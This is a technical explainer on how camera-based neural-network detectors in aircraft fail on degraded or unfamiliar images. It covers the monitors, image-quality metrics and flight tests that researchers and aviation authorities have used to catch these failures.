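# Monitoring image quality and training-data mismatch in aircraft vision systems

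## How a camera-based detector works and what its safety case assumes

An aircraft vision system consists of one or more cameras and software that finds objects in their images, such as other aircraft, a runway ahead or people on the ground. In recent designs, a neural network finds the objects. Engineers train the network on examples rather than writing rules for what an aeroplane looks like. They show it many images in which people have marked the aeroplanes, and adjust its internal parameters until its marks agree with the human ones. The trained network, called a detector, draws boxes around the objects in a new image and gives each box a class label and a confidence score.

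A detector's measured performance holds only for images like those its developers trained and tested it on. Haze, glare, a smeared lens or an unusual landscape can cause it to miss an aircraft or to mark one in empty sky, and its output may look normal when it does. Designers therefore add monitors, functions that run alongside the detector in flight and accept or reject an image or a single detection. What a monitor needs to check depends on how the detector works and on what its developers assumed when they argued that it was safe. Two aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), have publicly examined both questions with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control software.

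### From camera image to track

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024) describes Daedalean's visual traffic detection system, which finds aeroplanes, helicopters and drones in flight. The report comes from a joint project between Daedalean and EASA that ended in May 2021, and the 2024 edition adds an appendix. Existing equipment such as the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) relies on other aircraft carrying compatible equipment, whereas a camera can also detect aircraft without it. The designers intend the system to supplement existing equipment, not replace it.

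The analysis assumes a single forward-facing camera, fixed to the nose, that takes 12-megapixel colour images of 4290 x 2800 pixels. Conventional software prepares each image for the network by masking the parts that show the aircraft itself, rescaling the colour channels to a fixed mean and standard deviation, and cutting the image into tiles of 512 x 512 pixels. Tiling is needed because onboard memory usually limits how much the network can process at once. Covering the whole image takes at least 54 tiles.

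Each tile then goes through the detector itself, a convolutional neural network, which passes the image through successive layers of small learned filters. For each object it finds, the detector outputs the position and size of a box, a category and a confidence between 0 and 1. The confidence usually comes from a set of scores, one for each category and one for "no object". If the scores are 0.45 for fixed-wing aircraft, 0.45 for rotorcraft and 0.1 for no object, they strongly support the presence of an object but don't favor either category. The designers choose how high a score must be to count as a detection, based on the needs of the downstream systems.

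Conventional software then takes over again and groups the detections into tracks, each a series of detections over time that it attributes to one object. The tracker subtracts the aircraft's own movement between frames, so that a turn by the aircraft does not look like movement of the target. A detection that fits no existing track starts a tentative one, which the crew does not see until the tracker confirms it. If an object goes undetected for a few frames, the tracker can extrapolate its position from a model of its movement. It deletes tracks that no longer receive detections. At a fixed rate, for example once a second, the system sends out the category, relative position, size, time to collision and uncertainties for each confirmed track, along with a status message about its own health. A cockpit display shows this information to the pilot or, in a second version of the concept, a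 flight computer acts on it without a pilot.

The designers confined machine learning to single images. Conventional code, which engineers can analyse by established methods, handles everything that depends on time. The detector therefore cannot use earlier frames to find an aircraft in the present one, even if the aircraft was plainly visible a second earlier.

The other running example is a landing guidance system. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which one network finds the runway in the camera image, a second extracts the runway's geometry from a small crop, and conventional software computes the aircraft's position relative to the runway. Daedalean flew a prototype on a Cessna 182 in Florida on 31 March 2021, with FAA staff present. The function for detecting unfamiliar images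 was switched off because it was not yet complete. The FAA has continued to work on the subject, including in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026). DAL A is the strictest level of design assurance in aviation.

Both systems come with declared conditions of use, their operational design domain (ODD).

| Condition | Traffic detection | Landing guidance |
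|---|---|---|
| Flight rules and weather | Visual flight by day, in visual meteorological conditions | The same, with visibility of at least 4 km |
| Sun | From 1 hour after sunrise to 1 hour before sunset | More than 5° above the horizon |
| Height above ground | From 300 ft to at least 15,000 ft | 100 ft to 2,300 ft |
| Pitch | -30° to 30° | Up to 20° |
| Roll | -60° to 60° | Up to 30° |
| Distance | Objects no closer than 10 m | 0.3 to 2 nautical miles from the runway |

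Nearly all of these limits concern the flight, and an altimeter, a clock or an attitude sensor can check many of them. None is a numerical limit on image brightness, sharpness or noise. The landing system's conditions require the runway to stand out from its background, but they give no figure for contrast, so it has to be judged by eye. An aircraft can therefore stay well within every limit in the table while its camera produces an image that the detector cannot use.

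### Missed and false detections

A detector can fail to report an object that is present (a missed detection) or report one that is not there (a false detection). Both errors occurred during the Florida flights. During cruise between airports, the landing system briefly tracked a river with two bridges, which together resembled a runway and its two ends. At the last landing of the day, in low light well outside the declared conditions, the system found no runway. The FAA pilots remarked that in the evening they could see the runway when the system did not detect it.

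Counting such errors requires a rule for when a box is good enough, since a box never fits its object to the pixel. The usual measure is intersection-over-union (IoU), the area that the detector's box and the true box share, divided by the area that the two cover together:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not touch score 0. Suppose the true box is 100 x 100 pixels and the detector's box is the same size but shifted 20 pixels to the side. They share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, which gives an IoU of 0.67. Most applications require at least 0.5, so this detection would count as correct. For runways, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) require 0.7 in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, because a landing calls for accurate positions. At that threshold the box no longer matches the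 runway, so the box counts as a false detection and the runway counts as missed. Published error rates therefore depend on the threshold, and two figures for the same detector are comparable only if they use the same one.

Lowering the confidence threshold lets more boxes through, which tends to reduce missed detections but increase false ones. No setting eliminates both kinds of error. The tracker can discard a false detection that appears in only one frame, and it can bridge a short gap in detections, but it cannot recover an aircraft that the detector never reported.

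### What the performance guarantee covers

Engineers cannot verify a trained network by reading it, as they might read ordinary code, because its behaviour lies in what are usually millions of parameters with no individual meaning. EASA and Daedalean therefore rely on learning assurance, the planned activities that give evidence that a trained model meets its requirements on unseen data. At its centre stands a result from statistical learning theory. In words, the detector's expected error over the whole operating space is below the error that its developers measured, plus an allowance that shrinks as they collect more data. Cima and colleagues write it as

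$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{X}}\left[m\big(f(x),\hat f(x)\big)\right] < E_{\text{in}}(\hat f, D, m)+\varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is an input image and $\mathcal{X}$ is the operating space, meaning all the images the system may receive and the probability of each. The correct answer for the image is $f(x)$, the detector's answer is $\hat f(x)$, and $m$ is a score for the difference between them, where lower is better. On the right, $E_{\text{in}}$ is the average score over the development data $D$, and $\varepsilon$ is the allowance for images the developers never saw.

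Balduzzi and colleagues specify that the statement holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small number that covers the chance of having drawn an unlucky dataset. For a given $\delta$ and family of models, $\varepsilon$ approaches zero as the dataset grows.

Suppose developers score a finished detector as right or wrong on each of $n$ fresh, independent test images. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, then gives $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$. With 10,000 images and $\delta$ at 1%, $\varepsilon$ is about 1.5 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many images. The calculation is harder with training data, because training selects the network for doing well on those data, and $\varepsilon$ must account for that selection.

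All of this assumes that the training, validation and test images, as well as the images the camera takes in service, are independent draws from $\mathcal{X}$. If the developers collected their data over Switzerland in summer and the aircraft flies over snow, the two sides of the inequality refer to different populations. The inequality then no longer applies, so it places no limit on the error on the new images.

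Independent samples are hard to get even when the data come from the right places. A camera taking six frames a second, as in the landing system, delivers 10,000 frames in less than half an hour, but consecutive frames show almost the same scene and carry far less information than 10,000 independent ones. Dario and colleagues had the same problem when dividing their runway images into a training set and a validation set. Pictures of one runway are so alike that a random division would have put near-copies in both sets and overstated the detector's performance. They divided the images by runway instead, which left 6,410 training images from 22 runways and 1,458 validation images from 5. The sample size for judging how well the detector handles a new runway is arguably 5 rather than 1,458.

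In flight, dependence between frames also undermines the tracker. If a detector missed an aircraft in one frame out of ten and the misses were independent, five in a row would happen once in 100,000 sequences of five frames, and the tracker could bridge nearly all the gaps by extrapolation. Cima and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. Some errors are isolated, where changing a single pixel might correct the output and the next frame will probably be fine. Others occur because the aircraft has entered a region where the training data were thin or the task is inherently harder. The next frame comes from the same region, so a tracker designed for independent errors receives several bad inputs in a row.

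Even when its premise holds, the bound limits only the average error. If 2% of the operating space consists of views towards a low sun, and the detector fails on half of those images and 1% of the rest, its average error is about 2%, yet a pilot flying into a low sun has a system that fails half the time. Cima and colleagues propose examining the average error separately over parts of the operating space, but this leaves fewer test images for each part. Of 10,000 test images, about 200 would show the low sun, and for 200 images the formula above gives an allowance of nearly 11 percentage points instead of 1.5. The developers must also have thought to treat low sun as a separate part.

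### Residual risk and the kinds of monitor

Residual risk is the risk that remains after design, testing and monitoring. It includes errors that the bound permits, since its right-hand side is never zero, clusters of errors hidden by the average, and errors on images from outside the operating space that no monitor rejected. Each error counts according to the severity of the failure it can cause. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* treats AI safety risk mitigation separately from AI assurance, with its own objectives, so good test results are only part of what the agency expects.

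Monitors address the part of this risk that depends on the conditions the camera encounters in flight. Researchers in system safety and in machine learning developed them largely separately, using overlapping terms. Dario and colleagues propose classifying monitors by what they are meant to detect. Runway detection illustrates this classification well.

A sharp, sunlit photograph of a runway can still lie outside the operational design domain (ODD). In one study, the ODD allows a bank angle of at most 10 degrees, so an image taken at 15 degrees is outside it. An ODD monitor can reject that image using the attitude sensors alone, without analyzing the image. It does so even though the detector might have found the runway, because nobody designed or tested the system for that attitude.

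If the aircraft flies level on a normal approach with its camera out of focus, its position and attitude pass every check, but the blurred picture does not resemble the training images. The picture is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it does not come from the training distribution, the probability distribution that the training images can be treated as samples from. An OOD monitor in this scheme checks the input, for instance by comparing the picture's edge detail with the range found in training. The detector may still handle such an image correctly, as it did for about three quarters of the mildly defocused images in the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues.

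Finally, the detector may draw its box too short on a sharp image from a normal approach, reaching an IoU of only 0.6 even though the image closely resembles those in the training set. Neither of the other monitors should flag this image. It is out-of-model-scope (OMS), which means that this particular detector fails on it, whether or not it resembles the training data. Another detector might succeed on the same image. The true box isn't available for comparison in flight, so an OMS monitor has to infer the failure from signs in the detector's internal values or output.

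The categories overlap. The blurred runway is OOD in any case, and it is also OMS if the detector fails on it. Dario and colleagues distinguish the monitors by the data they use. They count any method that draws on the detector's internal values or outputs as OMS monitoring, although much of the machine-learning literature classifies such methods as OOD detection. They do so because, when an alarm comes from inside the network, an engineer cannot tell whether it was caused by an unusual image or by the network's error on an ordinary one.

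CoDANN II uses "out-of-distribution" more broadly. It defines the term relative to the operating space as well as the training set, and it includes checks of explicit parameters such as altitude, which Dario and colleagues would assign to ODD monitoring. It also mentions comparing the outputs of several networks, because they are likely to disagree about unfamiliar images. The newer scheme treats this as OMS monitoring. When Cima and colleagues call out-of-distribution detection an essential component of learning assurance, they mean this whole range of checks.

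## How degraded and unfamiliar images cause detection errors

A detector can miss objects or report false ones when an image lacks necessary detail, for example when a distant aeroplane fades into haze. It can make the same errors when a sharp, well-exposed image shows something it was not trained to handle. More training images help with an unfamiliar landscape, but they do little when the camera recorded no trace of the aeroplane.

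### Information the camera loses

Light from another aircraft or a runway passes through air, a lens and a sensor before it becomes an image, and detail can disappear at each stage.

| Cause | Effect on the image | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Distant target | The object covers a few pixels, or only one of 12 million | Missed detection |
| Low contrast with the background | The object's outline hardly differs from its surroundings | Missed detection |
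| Sun glare | Pixels near the sun saturate and stray light veils others | Missed detection near the sun, false detection of a reflection |
| Under-exposure | Surfaces differ by no more than the sensor noise | Missed detection |
| Blur from movement or poor focus | Fine detail spreads over neighbouring pixels | Missed detection or a badly placed box |
| Haze or fog | Contrast falls with distance | Missed detection, distant objects first |
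| Dirt or water on the lens | A patch of the image turns dim or distorted | Missed detection behind the patch, false detection of the patch |
| Sensor noise | Pixel values vary at random | Missed detection of faint objects, brief false detections |

Dirt stays in one place in the picture, so it can look like another aircraft on a collision course, which also stays nearly still when seen from an aircraft in straight flight. A lack of movement therefore does not prove that a spot is harmless.

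Size limits the range of any camera-based detector. Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues (2025) describe a camera-only collision avoidance system for drones in *Demonstrating ViSafe*. They calculate that its detector, AirTrack, can track an object with 95% probability if the object's diagonal spans about 14 pixels. With their cameras, the maximum range is 163.2 times the object's frontal diagonal, or 287 m for a six-rotor drone and 525 m for a larger winged one. At the closing speeds of their head-on tests, this gives the system 13 to 14 seconds to react. A helicopter with a diagonal of 4.27 m would reach the 14-pixel limit at about 700 m and shrink to a single pixel at nearly 10 km. AIN (2025), in a promotional-sounding article, claims that AI can identify an object from just a few pixels in one frame. The 14-pixel figure is more useful for a safety case because it comes with a probability.

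Haze removes contrast as distance grows. In uniform haze, the difference in brightness between two surfaces at the same distance $d$ shrinks by the factor

$$0.05^{\,d/V}$$

where $V$ is the visibility, by convention the distance at which 5% of the difference remains. The landing system's declared conditions allow a visibility of 4 km and a distance of 2 nautical miles (3.7 km). Together, these leave about 6% of the difference. A runway that would stand out from the grass by 50 grey levels in perfectly clear air would stand out by only 3, while at the near limit of 0.3 nautical miles it would keep about 33. An approach can therefore begin within both limits and still give the detector very little to work with.

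The FAA's second test flight in Florida shows how a camera can lose information that is present in the scene. The camera had a fixed aperture and an exposure limit of 5 milliseconds. Once exposure reaches such a limit, any further drop in daylight darkens the image proportionally. Longer exposures collect more light but blur the image when the aircraft turns. At 40 pixels per degree, a turn of 10 degrees per second smears each point over 2 pixels in a 5-millisecond exposure and over 20 pixels in a 50-millisecond exposure.

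The aircraft took off at 18:06, before sunset. The first few approaches had the sun in view and severe glare, and later ones took place during and after sunset. Balduzzi and colleagues report that, on the first of seven approaches to one runway, the system began giving guidance at about 1.4 nautical miles. This distance fell gradually as the light faded but stayed above 1 nautical mile. On the last of these approaches, the runway was barely visible in the camera image, but the guidance was still useful. Detection then failed completely at the final landing. The FAA pilots could still see the runway, which may be because the scene looked brighter to the people on board than it did in the camera images. Under-exposure would produce this gradual loss of range followed by complete failure, although one evening of flying is not a controlled experiment.

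Brightening a dark image in software does not restore detail that the sensor failed to record. Suppose the runway has a brightness of 12 grey levels, the grass has 9, and the noise is about 3. Multiplying everything by ten gives 120, 90 and about 30. The image now has normal brightness, but the difference between the runway and the grass is still no larger than the noise. Cima and colleagues warn that normalising an image in this way only moves the abnormality to another property of the image, which perhaps nobody is monitoring.

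### Sharp images of unfamiliar scenes

Machine-learning researchers distinguish two kinds of mismatch between training images and later ones. One is covariate shift, in which the distribution of images, $p(x)$, differs between training and flight, but the rule that links an image $x$ to its correct answer $y$, written $p(y\mid x)$, stays the same. For example, a runway surrounded by snow is still a runway, even if all the training images showed green fields. New terrain, differently worn or coloured runway markings and a new model of light aeroplane are other examples.

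In semantic shift, the image shows a kind of object that the training data did not contain, and the detector may have no correct category for it. For a detector whose only categories are aeroplanes, helicopters and drones, a balloon is a semantic shift, while a new helicopter model is a covariate shift. A closed runway is a less obvious example of semantic shift. Balduzzi and colleagues require that the landing system never mistake a closed runway for an open one. If every runway in the training data was open, the detector had no examples from which to learn the difference, and the crosses painted on a closed runway may not affect its output.

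A false detection by one network can cause a semantic shift in the input to the next. In the landing system, the second network receives a 128 x 128 pixel crop around whatever the first network marked as a runway. It always returns six numbers describing the runway's geometry, even if the crop shows a river. Balduzzi and colleagues treat crops from false detections as an important type of out-of-distribution input for the second network.

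Familiar conditions can also form an unfamiliar combination. A training set may include many images of snow and sunsets but none of snowy mountains at sunset. *AutoODD* (2025) describes an automated search for failures in AirTrack, using generated scenes that vary in time of day, cloud cover, background, season and weather. The listed options give 3 x 4 x 6 x 4 x 5 = 1,440 combinations, not counting variations in the other aircraft's type, distance or attitude.

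Generated images can fill such gaps cheaply, but they introduce their own mismatch. A renderer may draw edges too cleanly or leave out lens flaws and sensor noise, and a detector trained on its images may come to depend on details that don't appear in real camera images. Conversely, a detector trained on photographs may fail on a generated scene because of how the software drew it, so a failure found in simulation needs to be checked against real images.

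### Learned shortcuts and confident errors

A detector can match human labels by relying on shortcuts, which are features that merely accompany the object in the training images. For example, Cima and colleagues describe an aircraft detector that marked a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images showed R66 helicopters, whose rotor sits on a triangular part shaped much like a cone. This resemblance may explain the error. Engineers could test this by masking that part in pictures of real helicopters and measuring how far the detector's confidence falls.

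A better camera would not have prevented this error, since the cone was clearly visible. Ordinary testing might not reveal the shortcut either, because the triangular part is just as good a clue in test images of the same helicopters. Cima and colleagues also recall a machine-learning folk tale about a tank detector that relied solely on the time of day. They point out that its data should have included images with and without tanks at every time of day. A traffic detector would likewise need images with and without aircraft for each kind of background and light.

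Wrong detections of this kind can come with high confidence. A detector typically converts its internal scores $z_k$, one for each category, into confidences with the softmax function:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a detector gives a cone a score of 6 for "helicopter", 2 for "no object" and much lower scores for everything else. Its confidence in "helicopter" is then about 98%. This number depends only on how far one score exceeds the others. The confidences must add up to 100%, and no category stands for "unlike anything in training", so one category can receive almost all of the total when an unfamiliar object has a single familiar feature. Developers can calibrate confidences against observed accuracy, but the calibration holds only for images like those they calibrated on.

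### A measured case: aircraft above and below the horizon

Kapoor and colleagues measured how the background behind an aircraft affects a complete detection and avoidance system. They mounted the system on a six-rotor drone and flew it towards another aircraft head-on, from behind and on a crossing path. The other aircraft appeared above the horizon in half of these encounters and below it in the rest. Without avoidance, every encounter would have brought the two aircraft too close together. The team repeated the encounters in simulation under ten weather and light conditions, and sent the rendered images to the same onboard computer it used in flight.

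| Test | Encounters on each side of the horizon | Too close, above the horizon | Too close, below the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 6,000 | 605 (10%) | 5,466 (91%) |
| Flight | 6 | 0 | 4 (67%) |

The flights alone are weak evidence, because even if the horizon made no difference, all four failures in the twelve flights would fall on the same side about one time in 16. The simulation shows the same pattern in far larger numbers. Both tests measure the whole system, including the avoidance manoeuvre, but Kapoor and colleagues attribute the weakness mainly to vision. The system fails to keep a steady track when the background changes quickly, and they link this to biases or shortcuts the detector learned from its training data.

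Missing information is probably not the whole explanation, because an older system could find aircraft against the ground. *Below Horizon Aircraft Detection Using Deep Learning for Vision-Based Sense and Avoid* (James, Ford and Molloy, 2019) describes a system that combined a neural network with a filter that followed possible aircraft over successive frames. Its reported mean detection ranges were 1,972 m and 1,923 m in two sets of tests, and it also rejected moving cars in the second. These ranges can't be compared directly with ViSafe's because the aircraft and cameras were different.

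Failures were more common in simulation than in flight. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that the larger number of simulated runs captured more unusual cases, and they regard the simulation as a conservative estimate. But more runs do not by themselves raise a failure rate. The simulated weather may have been more difficult, or AirTrack may have handled the rendered images less well than the real ones it was trained on. Telling these explanations apart would require running the same detector on real and rendered versions of the same encounters.

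### Which errors more data can remove

Engineers call an error epistemic when it comes from the model, for example because its training data lacked certain scenes. An aleatory error comes from the measurement, when the image contains too little information to determine the answer. Any model would then be uncertain, and so would a trained person marking the image by hand.

Balduzzi and colleagues estimate both kinds in their second network by running four copies, trained in the same way from different random starting values. Each copy $M$ predicts a value $\hat\gamma_M$ and a variance for it. The total variance is a sum of two parts:

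$$\mathrm{Var}(\gamma\mid x)=\underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_M\big[\mathrm{Var}_M(\gamma\mid x)\big]}_{\text{aleatory}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_M\big[\hat\gamma_M(x)\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Suppose four copies of the vision model estimate a distance in the image as 39, 40, 40 and 41 pixels, each with a standard deviation of 5. The average of their variances is 25 and the variance of their estimates is 0.5, which suggests a poor image of a familiar scene. If the estimates are instead 20, 35, 45 and 60 pixels, each with a standard deviation of 1, the two values are 1 and 212.5, so the scene is probably unfamiliar. The variance of the estimates can be misleadingly small, because copies trained on the same images may all learn the same shortcut and agree on the wrong answer. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore say that developers must justify the assumption that the copies share no failure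 modes.

Fog can cause missed and false detections at once. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tested ground-based drone detection at controlled fog densities. It measured performance by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both types of error, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The score fell by 96% from clear air to the thickest fog, mainly because the detector missed more drones and its confidence dropped. Most of the decline came in light to moderate fog, so a test that compares only clear and bad weather would not show the narrow range in which the detector becomes unreliable.

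Training on foggy images raised the score by up to 0.320 but lowered clear-sky accuracy by 9.1%. The errors it removed were epistemic. Performance still collapsed in extreme fog, where the remaining errors are probably mostly aleatory, although a different model might avoid some of them. An aircraft's camera captures different backgrounds over longer distances, so the fog densities at which this detector failed do not apply to a detector in flight.

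Whether an error counts as aleatory also depends on the camera. More training data could not recover a runway that left no trace in the dark Florida images, but a more sensitive camera or a longer exposure might have recorded it. Night landing needs changes to both the camera and the data. In *Wayfinding, Day or Night*, Acubed, an Airbus innovation centre, describes adding new cameras and image processing to its landing system, flying to local airports to collect night images, and training its model on real and synthetic pictures from day and night.

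Balduzzi and colleagues attribute the false detections in the Florida flights mostly to a lack of data and a deliberate choice to accept more false detections in exchange for fewer missed ones. Adding pictures of rivers and bridges to the training data is a sensible remedy for the lack of data. For systematic errors in general, Cima and colleagues recommend correcting the training data first. If that is impossible, they advise identifying the part of the operating space where the errors occur and dealing with it by other means. Flight into a low sun is a likely candidate for this second approach, because more training images would not restore image detail lost to glare.

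## Measuring image quality in flight

An onboard computer can check for lost detail by calculating a few numbers from each image, such as its average brightness. Cima and colleagues call these numbers image quality metrics. They don't depend on what the image shows, so a dark picture of a runway and a dark picture of a forest can have the same brightness. The calculation is fast and does not involve the detector, so a monitor can reject an image before the detector processes it.

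For each metric, Cima and colleagues expect developers to establish how it varies in operation, which range is acceptable and how it affects the detector. The training and test images must then cover that range in realistic proportions.

### The metrics and what they catch

A colour image stores red, green and blue values ($R$, $G$ and $B$) for each pixel, usually from 0 to 255. Software can combine them into a single grey level $g$. In the table, $N$ is the number of pixels, $\bar g$ is the mean grey level and $p(i)$ is the share of pixels with grey level $i$.

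| Metric | Formula | What an unusual value can indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | $\frac{1}{N}\sum \max(R,G,B)$ | Under-exposure if low, over-exposure if high |
| Contrast | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum (g-\bar g)^2}$ | Haze or poor exposure if low |
| Entropy | $-\sum_{i=0}^{255} p(i)\log_2 p(i)$ | Little texture if low, possibly noise if high |
| Saturation | $\frac{1}{N}\sum \frac{\max(R,G,B)-\min(R,G,B)}{\max(R,G,B)}$ | Haze if low |
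| Amount of edges | Share of pixels where an edge filter gives at least 25 | Blur if low, possibly noise if high |

Cima and colleagues define brightness as the mean of the V channel in the hue, saturation, value (HSV) colour system, where a pixel's V is the largest of its red, green and blue values. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean grey level instead. A pixel of blue sky with red, green and blue values of 60, 120 and 240 has a V of 240 but a grey level of about 116 by the usual weighting, so a limit worked out with one definition does not suit the other.

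The same pixel has a saturation of 75%. If haze replaces half of its light with a neutral grey of 200, its values become 130, 160 and 220, and its saturation drops to 41%. Snow and concrete have low saturation even on a clear day.

Entropy measures how evenly the pixels spread over the grey levels. It is 0 for a uniformly grey image and reaches its maximum of 8 bits when all 256 levels are equally common. Torens and colleagues use it in place of contrast because contrast has no standard definition and low contrast tends to lower entropy. Images with the same entropy can still differ widely in contrast. An image with half its pixels at level 100 and half at 101 has an entropy of 1 bit and a contrast of 0.5 grey levels, while an image that is half black and half white has the same entropy but a contrast of 127.5.

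The edge filter is a Laplace filter, which compares each pixel with its neighbours. A common form is

$$L=g_{\text{left}}+g_{\text{right}}+g_{\text{above}}+g_{\text{below}}-4g$$

A sharp step of 30 grey levels gives a response of 30 and counts as an edge. If blur spreads that step over five equal steps, the largest response is 6 and the edge is no longer counted.

None of the first four metrics depends on where the pixels are. Shuffling all the pixels of a runway image would leave its brightness, contrast, entropy and saturation unchanged. Cima and colleagues therefore also mention measures based on the grey-level co-occurrence matrix, which records how often pairs of grey levels occur side by side. Its entry $P(i,j)$ is the share of neighbouring pixel pairs in which the first pixel has level $i$ and the second has level $j$. The usual formulas for the three measures they name are

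$$\text{uniformity}=\sum_{i,j}P(i,j)^2$$

$$\text{homogeneity}=\sum_{i,j}\frac{P(i,j)}{1+(i-j)^2}$$

$$\text{correlation}=\sum_{i,j}\frac{(i-\mu_1)(j-\mu_2)\,P(i,j)}{\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

where $\mu_1,\sigma_1$ and $\mu_2,\sigma_2$ are the mean and standard deviation of the first and second pixels in the pairs. Uniformity is high when a few pairs dominate, as in clear sky. Homogeneity is high when neighbours have similar levels. Correlation falls when random noise makes neighbours differ and usually rises when blur makes them alike. A chessboard of single black and white pixels has a correlation of -1 between horizontal neighbours, while an image with a black left half and a white right half has one close to 1. Their contrast and entropy are identical.

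### Turning training images into limits

A monitor needs limits that separate normal values from abnormal ones. Developers can set fixed limits by judgement, which is enough to reject a nearly black image. Torens and colleagues also derive limits from the training images, in a procedure that Dario and colleagues later adapted for runways:

1. Compute every metric for every training image and scale it to run from 0 to 1.
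2. Fit a smooth curve to the distribution of each metric's values.
3. Choose limits that cut off the rarest values, for example the outermost 1%.
4. In flight, compute the same metrics for each new image and reject it if any value lies outside its limits.

For the second step, they use the beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable shape parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

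$$f(x)=\frac{x^{\alpha-1}(1-x)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

The constant $B(\alpha,\beta)$ makes the total area under the curve 1. Suppose the training images have a mean brightness of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Setting both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 12 gives this mean and standard deviation, and puts about 1% of the area below 0.25 or above 0.75. The monitor would reject an image with a brightness of 0.2.

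The fitted curve may not match the data. If half the training images show dark forest and half show bright snow, their brightness has two peaks, but a beta curve fitted to the overall mean and spread may have a single peak between them. The monitor would then treat medium brightness as typical, although hardly any training images had it. The limits also depend on very few images. In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, 1% of the 6,410 training images is 64, or 32 at each end, and several of those may show the same runway.

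More importantly, none of the four steps uses the detector's results. The 1% threshold sets only how rare a value must be before the monitor rejects it, so the detector may still work well on values the monitor rejects or fail on values well within the accepted range.

Adding metrics increases the number of rejections. If four metrics were independent and each rejected 1% of normal images, together they would reject

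$$1-0.99^4\approx 3.9\%$$

For a camera taking six images a second, that is about 14 rejections a minute in normal conditions. This figure is only illustrative because real metrics are correlated: a dark image often also has low contrast and few edges. Whatever the correlation, the combined share of images rejected must be between 1% and 4%.

Torens and colleagues also describe a way to judge all the metrics at once, the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far an image's metrics $x$ lie from their training average $\mu$, taking account of how the metrics vary together:

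$$D(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each metric and how each pair varies together. Suppose entropy and edges have a correlation of 0.9 in training. If both are two standard deviations above average in an image, the distance is about 2. If entropy is two standard deviations above average and edges are two below, the distance is about 9, although each value alone may be within its limits. A single cut-off on $D$ can reject the second image and keep the first. Torens and colleagues describe the choice of cut-off as a trade-off, because rejecting more images should improve performance on the rest but leaves the aircraft without detections more often.

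### Flight tests of a landing monitor

Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested these ideas on a system that looks for people on the landing site of an air taxi. If it finds anyone, the aircraft must abort the landing. A missed detection is the more dangerous error, because the aircraft could land on a person. A false detection prevents an automatic landing, but this is safe as long as the aircraft has an alternative.

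To stand in for the air taxi, they flew a six-rotor drone with a downward-facing camera and a small onboard computer. The detector, a compact network called YOLOv7-tiny, processed up to 15 images a second. They had trained it on a public collection of aerial search-and-rescue images and on pictures from their own earlier flights.

Several sub-monitors ran beside it. One group checked the flight conditions:

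- **Height:** 20 to 50 m above the ground. The software subtracted the terrain's elevation, taken from a stored map, from the satellite-based altitude.
- **Speed:** at most 10 m/s, to limit motion blur.
- **Camera angle:** within 10 degrees of straight down.
- **Position:** inside one of four overlapping permitted areas, called geofences. A related check compared the drone's path and progress with the planned route.

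A separate monitor computed brightness, saturation, entropy and edges from each image. Torens and colleagues chose these four properties after interviewing experts in machine perception. A software switch treated the detector's bounding boxes as trustworthy only if the flight conditions and the image both passed their checks. The ground station displayed the camera image with the boxes and warnings, but the monitors were not connected to the autopilot.

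The team made twelve flights over the same waypoints at Cochstedt airport in October 2022, using mannequins instead of people on all but the first. They deliberately broke the limits on half the flights.

| Flight | Conditions | Within the flight limits? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | 40 m, 5 m/s, camera straight down | Yes |
| 3 | 20 m, with a last leg at 30 m, 5 m/s | Yes |
| 4 | 20 m, 15 m/s | No, too fast |
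| 5 | 80 m, 5 m/s | No, too high |
| 6 | 10 m, 5 m/s | No, too low |
| 9, 10 | 40 m, 5 m/s, camera tilted 45° forward or backward | No, wrong angle |
| 11 | 15 m, 15 m/s | No, too low and too fast |
| 12 | 40 m, 5 m/s, adhesive tape over the lens | Yes |

The camera recorded 6,993 images. Torens and colleagues picked 587 at random and marked the mannequins in them by hand, 684 in all. They then measured the detector's precision, the share of its boxes that matched a mannequin, and its recall, the share of mannequins it found. A box counted as a match if its intersection over union (IoU) with a marked mannequin was at least 0.5.

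| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Only images within the flight limits | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The detector missed almost half of the mannequins overall, but only 13% when height, speed and camera angle were within the limits. This improvement came entirely from filtering by those three conditions, since the comparison did not use the four image metrics. The test also does not show how often the monitor would reject images in ordinary service, because the team chose flights that broke the limits.

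The twelfth flight tested the image metrics with three layers of transparent tape on the lens, which blurred the picture as a lens fault might. Brightness, saturation and entropy were much the same as on the other flights, so none of them could have revealed the blur. The edge metric was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it, so any limit between these values would have rejected every image taken through the tape and kept the rest.

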